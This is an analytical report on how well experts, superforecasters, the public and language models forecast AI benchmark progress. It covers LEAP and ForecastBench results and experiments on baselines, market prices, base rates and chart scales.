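LEAP is the best test of whether well-informed people can forecast from a baseline, because Murphy and colleagues chose its members for expertise and gave them background data with every question. The experts are computer scientists who work on AI, economists who study its effects, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers. The institute looked for highly cited authors, people who had written the top-rated papers at leading conferences, contributors to major AI models, and staff at policy organisations. It also let invitees recommend others.

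By the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies.

The institute approached a list of about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey, not counting people who joined on a recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 28% of those who responded to the first survey but 14% of the original list. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the list. The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, which hardly changed the overall results.

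But weighting can't fully replace the missing company employees. They are the most likely to know about unreleased models, as the GPT-4 example shows, and those who join a public panel may be less willing or able to use what they know.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

Experts and members of the public were both shown that the best FrontierMath score was 19%. The median expert predicted that it would rise to 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 had reached 29% by August 2025, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The actual gain in 2025 was about 22 points, compared with the 12 that experts predicted and the 8 that the public predicted.

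The experts also did worse than the 2025 survey's respondents, who half a year earlier had predicted 40% for the same date. LEAP's experts had more recent information and a baseline from tests by Epoch AI, the source that would also be used to resolve the question. If forecasters had mainly lacked an accurate current figure, LEAP's experts should have done better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier respondents were unusually optimistic and their median was partly lucky. But LEAP's baseline was about as good as a baseline can be, and its experts still predicted only 55% of the actual gain.

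One LEAP respondent questioned whether 19% was a good measure of current performance, arguing that OpenAI's existing models might already score well above 30% with very large amounts of computing power. A benchmark score depends on how much the testers spend as well as on the model.

The later FrontierMath forecasts look much worse. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert had predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by then. Todd's own forecast for 2030 was 97%, higher than most, but he still greatly underestimated how fast scores would rise.

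The test has changed since the forecasts, however. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors were in the answers, the old version would have marked correct solutions as wrong and understated what models could do. The 94% may therefore not be comparable with the original 19%, and LEAP's rules call for a run on the April 2025 version where possible. The update doesn't make the forecast for 2025 more accurate, because that forecast resolved on the old problems.

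### A small benchmark and a late measurement

LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

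A reader commenting under the institute's post explains that these numbers jump around so much because the set had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 points. When the survey ran, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' 14% forecast amounted to about two problems solved by a single model. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 53% that Todd reports matches eight.

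On such a small test, luck also pushes up the record. If ten models each had a 20% chance of solving any given problem, each would solve three on average, but there would be an 83% chance that at least one solved five or more. The record would rise without any model improving, and it could never fall again. Forecasters who treated the current score as a measure of typical ability would then forecast too low, whatever their views on AI. Such luck is unlikely to explain all of a jump from one problem to eight, but it could explain part of it.

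In the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, respondents saw a baseline of 1.5 hours and predicted METR's time horizon for the end of the year, this time at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase over the baseline was already more than 80% of the gain that experts expected by the end of December.

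If the measurement had come three weeks sooner, adding the same expected gain of 1.9 hours would have given a forecast of 5 hours, and multiplying by the same growth factor would have given 7 hours. Todd predicted 6 hours and thought in October that the prediction was on track.

The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025, and Todd puts the outcome at 5.7%. Respondents had started from a baseline of 2%, which was probably about half the true value. If so, they slightly overestimated the increase, expecting 2 percentage points when the rise was about 1.6, and their forecast was too low only because the baseline was. This is the only case here in which a correct baseline alone would have made the forecast roughly accurate.

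### Todd's scorecard

Todd compared several kinds of forecaster over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mainly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, things these leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

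That order may partly reflect differences in information, since company leaders see results months before they appear in public benchmark tables. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, which would make them look like better forecasters than they are when progress happens to be fast.

Other forecasts in Todd's review were also too conservative. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven chosen in 2000 for their importance), in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had given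 a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, and Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others had expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point, and so far there haven't been any. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high. However, Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several of the forecast dates had not arrived, so the review is less systematic than a tournament score.

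### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows the change forecasters expected divided by the change that happened. A perfect forecast gets 100% and a no-change forecast gets 0%. A forecast between 0% and 200% was closer to the outcome than the starting value was. The XPT rows have no entry in that column because they give the probability that each group assigned to the actual result. A dash under "starting value" means that the published account of the results gives no figure.

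| Forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of actual change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest: MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| 2021 contest: MMLU, June 2022 | – | 57.1% | about 68% | – |
| XPT: MATH | 7%, then 50% | superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | reached | – |
| XPT: MMLU | – | superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | reached | – |
| XPT: QuALITY | – | superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | reached | – |
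| XPT: Olympiad gold by 2025 | no gold | superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | reached | – |
| AI 2025: RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| AI 2025: SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% from 55%, 177% from 71.7% |
| AI 2025: Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| AI 2025: OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| AI 2025: FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% from 2%, 96% from 24% |
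| AI 2025: revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| AI 2025: public concern about technology | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |
| LEAP: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | 55% |
| LEAP: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | about 7% | 14% | at least 53% | at most 16% |
| LEAP: METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours | not yet known |
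| LEAP: work hours using AI, 2025 | 2% | 4% | 5.7% | 54% |

Of the eleven forecasts with a percentage in the last column, only the one on public concern was less accurate than a no-change forecast. The XPT's individual forecasters did much worse, but they faced a harder test. The forecasts here are group medians, which tend to beat individuals, and ten of the eleven quantities were rising fast enough that almost any forecast of growth would have been more accurate than a forecast of no change.

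On nine of the eleven questions, people expected too little change. The exceptions were public concern and SWE-bench Verified, where many people had started from a score that didn't count. Forecasts may have been pulled toward the baseline, but the pattern fits equally well with forecasters ignoring the baseline and underestimating how fast AI would improve.

### Few independent tests

Many of the seventeen rows share a cause, so they provide less evidence than seventeen independent results would. A single new model can raise the best score on several benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who fails to foresee it will be wrong on all of them.

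How unlikely the four XPT results were under the forecasts depends on how correlated the results were. Suppose that each probability is the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts. If they always rose and fell together, it would be the smallest of the four probabilities, 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The truth is probably nearer the second pair of figures, because language models drove the three test scores and much of the same research went into the Olympiad result. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic, but the experts might only have been somewhat unlucky.

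The results also depend on when each survey ran. The best MATH score rose by 43 points in the first year of Steinhardt's contest and by 19 points in the second. Forecasters who expected a gain of 20 points every year would have been 23 points too low in 2022 but only 1 point too high in 2023. The 2025 and LEAP forecasts cover a period when AI progressed faster than it had before 2024, and Todd, like many others, had been unsure whether the faster pace would last.

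Comparing the surveys doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in too many ways. The 2025 respondents and LEAP's experts forecast the same FrontierMath score, but they had different baselines, different amounts of time left and different views about AI. The o3 announcement comes closest to allowing a comparison within one survey, but forecasters learned of the new score and the sudden jump at the same time.

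Everyone who answered in LEAP and the 2025 survey saw a baseline, so the table can't show how the baseline affected their forecasts. LEAP's experts expected 55% of the FrontierMath gain, but they might have expected 30% or 90% if they hadn't seen the 19% baseline.

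## What happens when only the supplied information differs

A split-sample test on questions with known outcomes is the clearest way to find out whether a briefing improves forecasts. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such test on AI capability questions. The nearest evidence comes from studies of AI models forecasting other events and of people forecasting a laboratory trial or the economy.

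In a randomised survey in March 2024, Menon and Zhang told some respondents that job-threatening AI would arrive soon and others that it was further away, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The first group was not significantly more alarmed than the second. This fits the earlier finding that a number has little effect unless people compare it with the quantity they are estimating, since the survey supplied a date but asked about jobs and policy. The survey had no outcomes to score, so it can't show whether the date made anyone more accurate.

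### Language models with and without a market price

The largest controlled comparison used AI models as the forecasters. It comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well language models predict real events. In the first round, in July 2024, 17 models answered 1,000 questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

Half of the questions, such as whether a chess player's rating will rise, came from public statistics. The institute calls these dataset questions. The other half, the market questions, came from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. This report calls that probability the crowd forecast.

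The researchers ran the same models on the same questions several times, changing what the prompt contained. Some prompts included the market price from about ten days before the forecasts were due, some included summaries of news articles, and some included both or neither. The table gives Brier scores on the market questions for four models. All four had instructions to list reasons for and against before answering.

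| Model | Neither | News only | Price only | Price and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.106 | 0.111 |

Lower scores are better, and the price lowered every model's score by 17% to 39%. The news alone made almost no difference. All four models did worse with both the price and the news than with the price alone, perhaps because the articles led them to give less weight to the most useful number in the prompt. A longer briefing can therefore produce worse forecasts than a short one, at least for models of that generation.

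The comparison covers only the market price. On the dataset questions, each model scores the same with or without the extra information, so nothing relevant seems to have changed between the two runs. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that every dataset question in the current version of the test includes the latest value of the statistic. That value is the closest thing in ForecastBench to a FrontierMath baseline, and the published results don't show how models do without it.

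### When the price is also the answer

Some of the improvement in that table may come from the scoring. Many market questions had not resolved when Karger and colleagues published, so they scored those forecasts against the crowd's most recent probability. A model that received the price had already seen a number very close to the one used to score it.

Two short formulas show when this matters. If an event has a true probability p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of:

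(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the cost of chance, which no forecaster can avoid. If the crowd's probability c stands in for the outcome, the score is:

(f − c)²

Scoring models against the crowd's forecast instead of the real outcome gives the same expected difference between them if the crowd is right, but it rewards copying the crowd even when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 30%, one model copies it, and another answers 50%. If the true probability is 30%, the copier's expected score against the outcome is 0.21 and the other model's is 0.25, where lower is better. Scored against the crowd, they get 0 and 0.04, which is the same difference of 0.04. If the true probability is 50%, the copier's expected score against the outcome is 0.29 and the other model's is 0.25, but scoring against the crowd still puts the copier ahead by 0.04.

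In the first results, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.074 on market questions, and submitting the market price on the due date would have scored 0.073. By August 2026, 57 of those questions had resolved. The pseudonymous forum author Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on these and the price scored 0.100. The apparent tie had become a lead for the superforecasters, but 57 questions from a single round are too few to be sure of it.

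Those superforecasters had also seen a price, about ten days older than the one they beat. Some mention it in their written explanations, and one calls a price of 36% "about right". They evidently improved on the supplied price despite having seen it, but nobody tested a group of superforecasters who hadn't.

Dominus also repeated the comparison between models with and without the price, using only questions that had resolved. Across 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 runs, the price improved the score in 29 runs. Scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. The median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102. The improvement is therefore large and doesn't depend on scoring against the crowd.

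### Copying the price

Critics of these scores object that a model can do well by repeating the price instead of forecasting. Some models do roughly that. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it received. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always copied the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the same scale, higher than the 68.1 that the models achieved with the price. On average, then, the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have.

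This is a strong objection to a ranking of forecasting skill. It doesn't undermine the finding that the price helps, since someone who needs an accurate probability has no reason to care who produced it. But it changes what the finding means, because the models became more accurate by using a good forecast that somebody else had already made.

The questions also made copying the price unusually effective. About half of them had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considered them nearly settled. A model that copies a price of 3% scores 0.0009 if the event doesn't happen, while one that has to guess and predicts 30% scores 0.09.

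The models in the 2024 table are now old. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. The round did include a group stage, when they could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but it lasted only about half of the nine days.

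Even if models forecast as accurately as people, they may react differently to a supplied number. The newest systems are also harder to test. The leading one writes its own search queries and retrieves recent information, so an experimenter who leaves the market price out of the prompt can't be sure the system hasn't found it.

### Telling models to use base rates

A base rate leaves the forecaster with more work to do than a market price, which is already someone else's forecast. The evidence that base rates help models is also much weaker.

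Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations. In one variation, they asked the model how often similar events had happened and told it to start from that figure and adjust for the details of the case.

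This lowered the Brier score by 0.011. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the gain is about 5%, close to the 6% to 11% that an hour of training gave the Good Judgment volunteers. But the researchers tested 37 variations, so a few will look this good by luck. After correcting for that, they could not distinguish the gain from zero. Asking for several reference classes lowered the score by only 0.004.

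Two variations clearly made forecasts worse. Telling models to reason in a Bayesian way, by starting from a prior probability and revising it with each piece of evidence, raised the Brier score by 0.030. Telling them to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033. The Bayesian result suggests that sound forecasting advice doesn't always produce good forecasts, since the method is correct in principle and resembles the base-rate instruction. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, which averaged 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. The models may have treated each consideration as stronger evidence than it was.

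All of these prompts told the model to find a base rate but none supplied one, so the test didn't measure the effect of supplying a correct base rate. A model that invents a poor reference class and starts from it may forecast no better. A randomised test that included the actual frequency in half of the prompts would be cheap to run, but people might respond differently from models.

A model's bias can also make a forecasting method look effective. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) tested prompts based on superforecasters' methods and found that a simple forecaster built on Google's PaLM 2 seemed to do well, probably because the model tends to give low probabilities. That tendency produces good scores when most of the events in a question set don't happen. The events in recent AI capability questions have tended to happen, so the same bias would have led to worse scores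 on them.

### Advice from an AI assistant

Advice can also improve people's forecasts. In *AI-augmented predictions*, some participants forecast with an assistant built on a strong language model, which gave either good or noisy advice. Others used a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. Excluding one question with an extreme result, the good assistant raised accuracy by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, compared with the weaker model.

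The noisy assistant therefore improved forecasts about 70% as much as the good one. Much of the benefit may have come from having a capable model to question and argue with, which a fixed paragraph of background cannot offer. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made people's forecasts too alike, which was the main worry about giving everyone the same information. However, the figures depend on leaving out that one question, and the researchers called for more work on whether the pattern holds.

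### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The wet-lab study by Parry and colleagues resembles a test of supplied information on a question about AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks that are steps toward reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

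| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the trial, whereas they usually underestimate AI's benchmark results. This is a reason to doubt that forecasts about AI are always too low. The trial measured what beginners could do in the lab with a model's help, while benchmarks measure what the model itself can do.

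Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Their median forecast for the group with language models in a 2026 repeat of the trial was 7%, and half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030 the median was 11%. The supplied result influenced these forecasts, because the median forecast for the 2025 trial had been 27%.

Nobody can yet tell whether the new forecasts are more accurate. The result is good evidence about the summer of 2025, but it rests on very few successes. The published percentages match five people out of 76 in the internet group and four out of 77 in the other. If the true success rate stayed at 5.2% and another 77 people tried, luck would typically move the result by about 2.5 points in either direction. The forecasters' middle range was only 1.5 points wide, or about one extra success. They agreed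 closely on a typical outcome, but the actual outcome may not be close to it.

The forecasts of biological risk are even harder to check. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. After seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If no such outbreak happens, the Brier score will be 0.000009 for the 0.3% estimate and 0.000004 for the 0.2% estimate, a difference far too small to show which was better.

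The narrower spread of opinion isn't evidence of accuracy either. Five forecasters who say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% may all move to 7% after reading a striking result. They are much more accurate if the truth is 7%, but if it is 20%, their median has moved from the right number to a wrong one. Forecasters who converge on a result inherit its errors, as they would with a stale baseline.

The trial was randomised but the forecasting study wasn't, because every respondent in the second round saw the same material. Some of the change might have happened anyway during the three months between rounds. The institute could have tested this by showing the results to half of the respondents and asking everyone to forecast a repeat of the trial, though somebody would still have to run the repeat.

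### Rating the present first

Another kind of experiment gives people no information and only makes them think about the present separately from the future. In April 2012, Comerford and Soll (2025, *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*) randomly assigned 518 Americans to one of two versions of a question about the economy. The direct version asked whether the economy would get better or worse over the next year. The indirect version asked people to rate the economy now and a year from now, and the researchers compared the ratings.

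| Forecast for the coming year | Direct question | Two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 39% | 58% |
| Same | 22% | 36% |
| Worse | 39% | 6% |

Unemployment later fell from 8.2% to 7.5%, so the indirect version fitted the outcome better. It also narrowed the gap between political parties. On a scale from −1 for "worse" to 1 for "better", Democrats were 0.85 more optimistic than Republicans when respondents answered the direct question and 0.16 more when they gave two ratings.

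Comerford and Soll explain this as attribute substitution, answering an easier question than the one asked. People asked whether the economy will improve tend to report how they feel about it now. In 2012 many felt bad about it, so they said it would get worse. When people give two ratings instead, the same bad feeling lowers both, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one from the other.

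A single year of recovery is a weak test of accuracy, because any format that made people more hopeful would have looked better. The researchers' other test is stronger, although it asked about past changes rather than future ones. People estimated how much the poll ratings of Donald Trump and Joe Biden had changed. Trump's approval had risen by 4 points and Biden's favourability had fallen by 3. The root-mean-square error for Trump was 18.4 points with the direct question and 10.5 with the indirect format, which asked for separate estimates for each date. For Biden, the errors were 27.7 and 16.3. The indirect format reduced error for both the rise and the fall, so it does more than make people optimistic.

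But both true changes were small, so errors of 18 and 28 points mean that many people guessed very large changes. The indirect format helped largely by making those guesses smaller. If it also leads people to expect smaller changes in a benchmark score, it would make forecasts worse on questions where forecasters already underestimate the change.

Neither version included the current value. An AI survey could do the same by asking respondents to estimate today's best FrontierMath score and forecast next year's before showing them the current score. Their answers would show how much of each forecast error came from a mistaken view of the present. Comerford and Soll's results are a reason to ask the two questions separately, but not a reason to expect benchmark forecasts to improve as much as the poll estimates did.

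### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The improvement on ForecastBench is the best measured of these results but the least transferable. A market price already includes what the crowd expects, so copying it produces a reasonable forecast, whereas a benchmark score only describes the past. Somebody who copied LEAP's FrontierMath baseline would have missed the 2025 outcome by more than twice as much as the median expert did. The equivalent of a price would be another group's forecast, such as the superforecasters' median shown to the experts. That would probably help people who know less than that group, but the experts' forecasts would no longer be independent, which is what makes surveying them worthwhile.

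The copier's score is useful in AI surveys, where it is the score of the no-change forecast. An organiser can calculate it as soon as a question resolves.

Adding news to the price may well make people's forecasts worse too, because people also have limited attention and LEAP's participants spend only about eight minutes on each question. They could overlook one important number among a dozen irrelevant ones. But this is a guess based on four models, and people can decide to ignore an irrelevant article, which those models apparently did poorly.

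Base-rate instructions had a weak effect, so organisers should not expect much from asking forecasters to "consider similar cases" without providing any. For human forecasters, the better evidence is still the Good Judgment training, which taught volunteers how to choose the cases. The wet-lab study shows that experts will move their forecasts a long way toward a single new measurement, so organisers need to be surer of a figure they supply than of one that respondents look up.

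None of this replaces a direct test, which would be feasible but slow. If a briefing made the panel's median more accurate on 60% of questions, an organiser would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from chance. At LEAP's pace of five or six questions a month, that would take about three years, and longer in practice because a single new model can settle several questions at once. If the briefing helped on 75% of questions, about 30 questions, or roughly six surveys, would be enough.

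## Which trend and which past cases to show

An organiser who gives forecasters the current value of a quantity can also show them its history. The chart might start last month or five years ago, with a linear or logarithmic vertical axis. The organiser might also include past cases from outside the series, such as older benchmarks or earlier technologies. Different histories suggest different forecasts, and the organiser has to choose what to show before anyone knows which will predict better.

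### Why people underestimate growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) summarizes their results and adds an example, an index that rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the index would reach about 22,000 in 1980.

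People did apply a constant growth factor, but it was much too small. If the true factor is e^b per year, where b is the growth rate, the typical person used:

α × e^(βb)

β is the share of the growth rate that the person takes into account. The other number, α, reflects a general willingness to name large numbers and was usually 1 or a little more. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example b is 1, so with α at 1, someone who saw the numbers would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and predict about 400 for 1980. Someone who saw a graph would predict about 180.

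Timmers and Wagenaar suspect that people look at the differences between successive numbers more than at their ratios. The differences in the example are 4, 13, 35 and 93, which make a rise of 20,000 hard to imagine. A falling series is easier to continue, because the answer must lie between the last number and zero. When 35 students continued falling series, about a quarter got it right. Organisers can sometimes chart a falling quantity instead of a rising one, for example the cost of a fixed amount of AI work instead of the amount of work a dollar buys.

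More data points can make forecasts worse. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), showed 128 students the same curves as sets of three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. For a curve running from 3 to 148, the fitted model gives a forecast of about 780 for the three-number group and 320 for the seven-number group, while the correct answer was about 8,100. The bigger jumps between the three numbers seem to have made students more willing to give large forecasts, but no more sensitive to the growth rate.

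These students had 20 seconds per problem, and an AI researcher with a calculator should do much better. But a respondent who glances at a chart and drags a point to wherever looks right is doing much the same task as the students. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends on scatterplots. Participants continued linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they pointed to the answer or gave a number. LEAP's platform offers the same two ways of answering.

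The way a briefing describes growth also affects forecasts. In an experiment on infectious disease, *Intuition and exponential growth* compared people who read that cases grew by 26% a day with people who read that cases doubled every three days, an equivalent rate. The correct forecast was close to a million cases, but the median forecast was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Warning people that they tend to underestimate exponential growth may help less. In a related experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that more than 80% of the people forecasting case numbers expected others to underestimate them, and then underestimated the numbers themselves.

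### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage rate therefore looks like a straight line, which people extend well. Even so, experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic did not find that logarithmic charts improved forecasts.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Estimates were much more accurate with logarithmic charts than with linear ones when cases grew by about 31% a day. The advantage shrank for faster epidemics, where a linear chart with a well-chosen axis did nearly as well. The worst underestimates came from linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000, far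 above the data. A FrontierMath chart whose axis runs to 100% also leaves a score of 19% near the bottom.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found the opposite with about 2,000 US residents. Respondents saw a chart of actual Covid-19 deaths, which stood at 39,014, and forecast the total a week later. The total turned out to be 54,256. The average forecast was 63,429 with a linear chart and 71,250 with a logarithmic one, according to the researchers' figures quoted in Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020).

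The results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, the logarithmic chart raised forecasts, which improved accuracy when growth was fast and reduced it when growth was slowing. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand and used imaginary epidemics that kept growing by more than 20% a day. Romano's respondents had to forecast a week in which actual US deaths grew by only about 5% a day.

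In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested chart reading separately from forecasting. They randomly gave 95 Lithuanian students a linear or a logarithmic chart of the same invented epidemics in three countries. The table shows the share who answered correctly.

| Question | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases were there on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
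| In which of two periods did cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| Which country's path will a third country follow? | 60% | 96% |

Students did better with the linear chart on the three questions about the past and with the logarithmic chart on the one about the future. When they forecast a number, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. A short lesson reduced the errors with both charts.

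An organiser who picks an axis therefore also nudges forecasts up or down, usually without meaning to. Printing the figures beside the chart would at least prevent people from misreading the values, and Wagenaar's experiments suggest people extrapolate better from numbers than from charts.

### Extrapolating FrontierMath

Forecasters who do the arithmetic correctly still have to choose what kind of curve to extend. The best FrontierMath score was 19% in April 2025 and 40.7% at the end of the year. Todd reports that it was 94% by September 2026. Both intervals are about eight and a half months, so extending a curve through the first two scores by one more interval gives a forecast to compare with the third.

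The simplest method adds the same number of points again. The score rose by 21.7 points in the first period, so the forecast for September 2026 is 40.7 + 21.7, or about 62%.

A straight line would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible, so forecasters often work with log-odds instead. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are:

ln(p / (1 − p))

A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in the score, steepest at 50% and flatter near 0% and 100%. The odds of solving a problem, p / (1 − p), rose from 0.235 in April 2025 to 0.686 at the end of the year, a 2.9-fold increase. Another increase of that size would give odds of about 2, or a score of 67%.

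Todd suggests a reason people expect too little progress here. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, which Todd had not fully appreciated when making earlier forecasts. If progress is steady in this sense, the score should keep growing by the same factor, which gives 87%.

| What stays constant | Forecast for September 2026 | Date the forecast reaches 94% |
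|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 62% | September 2027 |
| Growth factor of the odds | 67% | January 2028 |
| Growth factor of the score | 87% | October 2026 |

The last method came closest, but it is the hardest to defend for a test already at 40%, because one more step would take the score to 187%. At low scores it nearly agrees with the log-odds method. Doubling a score from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the odds, but doubling it from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.

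### The test changed halfway through

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the 94% almost certainly comes from the version of the test that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. In May, Epoch AI had announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final share, including the harder Tier 4, was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another five (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

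According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked similarly on the new version of FrontierMath but all scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tiers 1 to 3 with 87%. On the old version, when GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that even the pooled attempts of many models would solve fewer than 70% of the problems. Some of the rest were presumably too hard, and others were broken.

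To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose models could not score on some of the 128 flawed problems, but would have done as well on them as on the others if those problems had been sound. Dividing the recorded scores by the share of problems on which models could score gives corrected scores for 2025, which the same two methods can extend.

| Flawed problems that could earn nothing | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Straight line, September 2026 | Log-odds, September 2026 |
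|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Half | 24% | 52% | 79% | 78% |
| All | 33% | 71% | 109% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the log-odds forecast is only two points below the actual 94%. That row is an extreme case, because models probably earned points on some flawed problems. Still, much of the apparent sudden acceleration in 2026 may come from correcting the test. Epoch AI compared the rankings, which implies that it scored older models on the new version. A chart of those scores would be much safer to show forecasters than one that joins the two versions.

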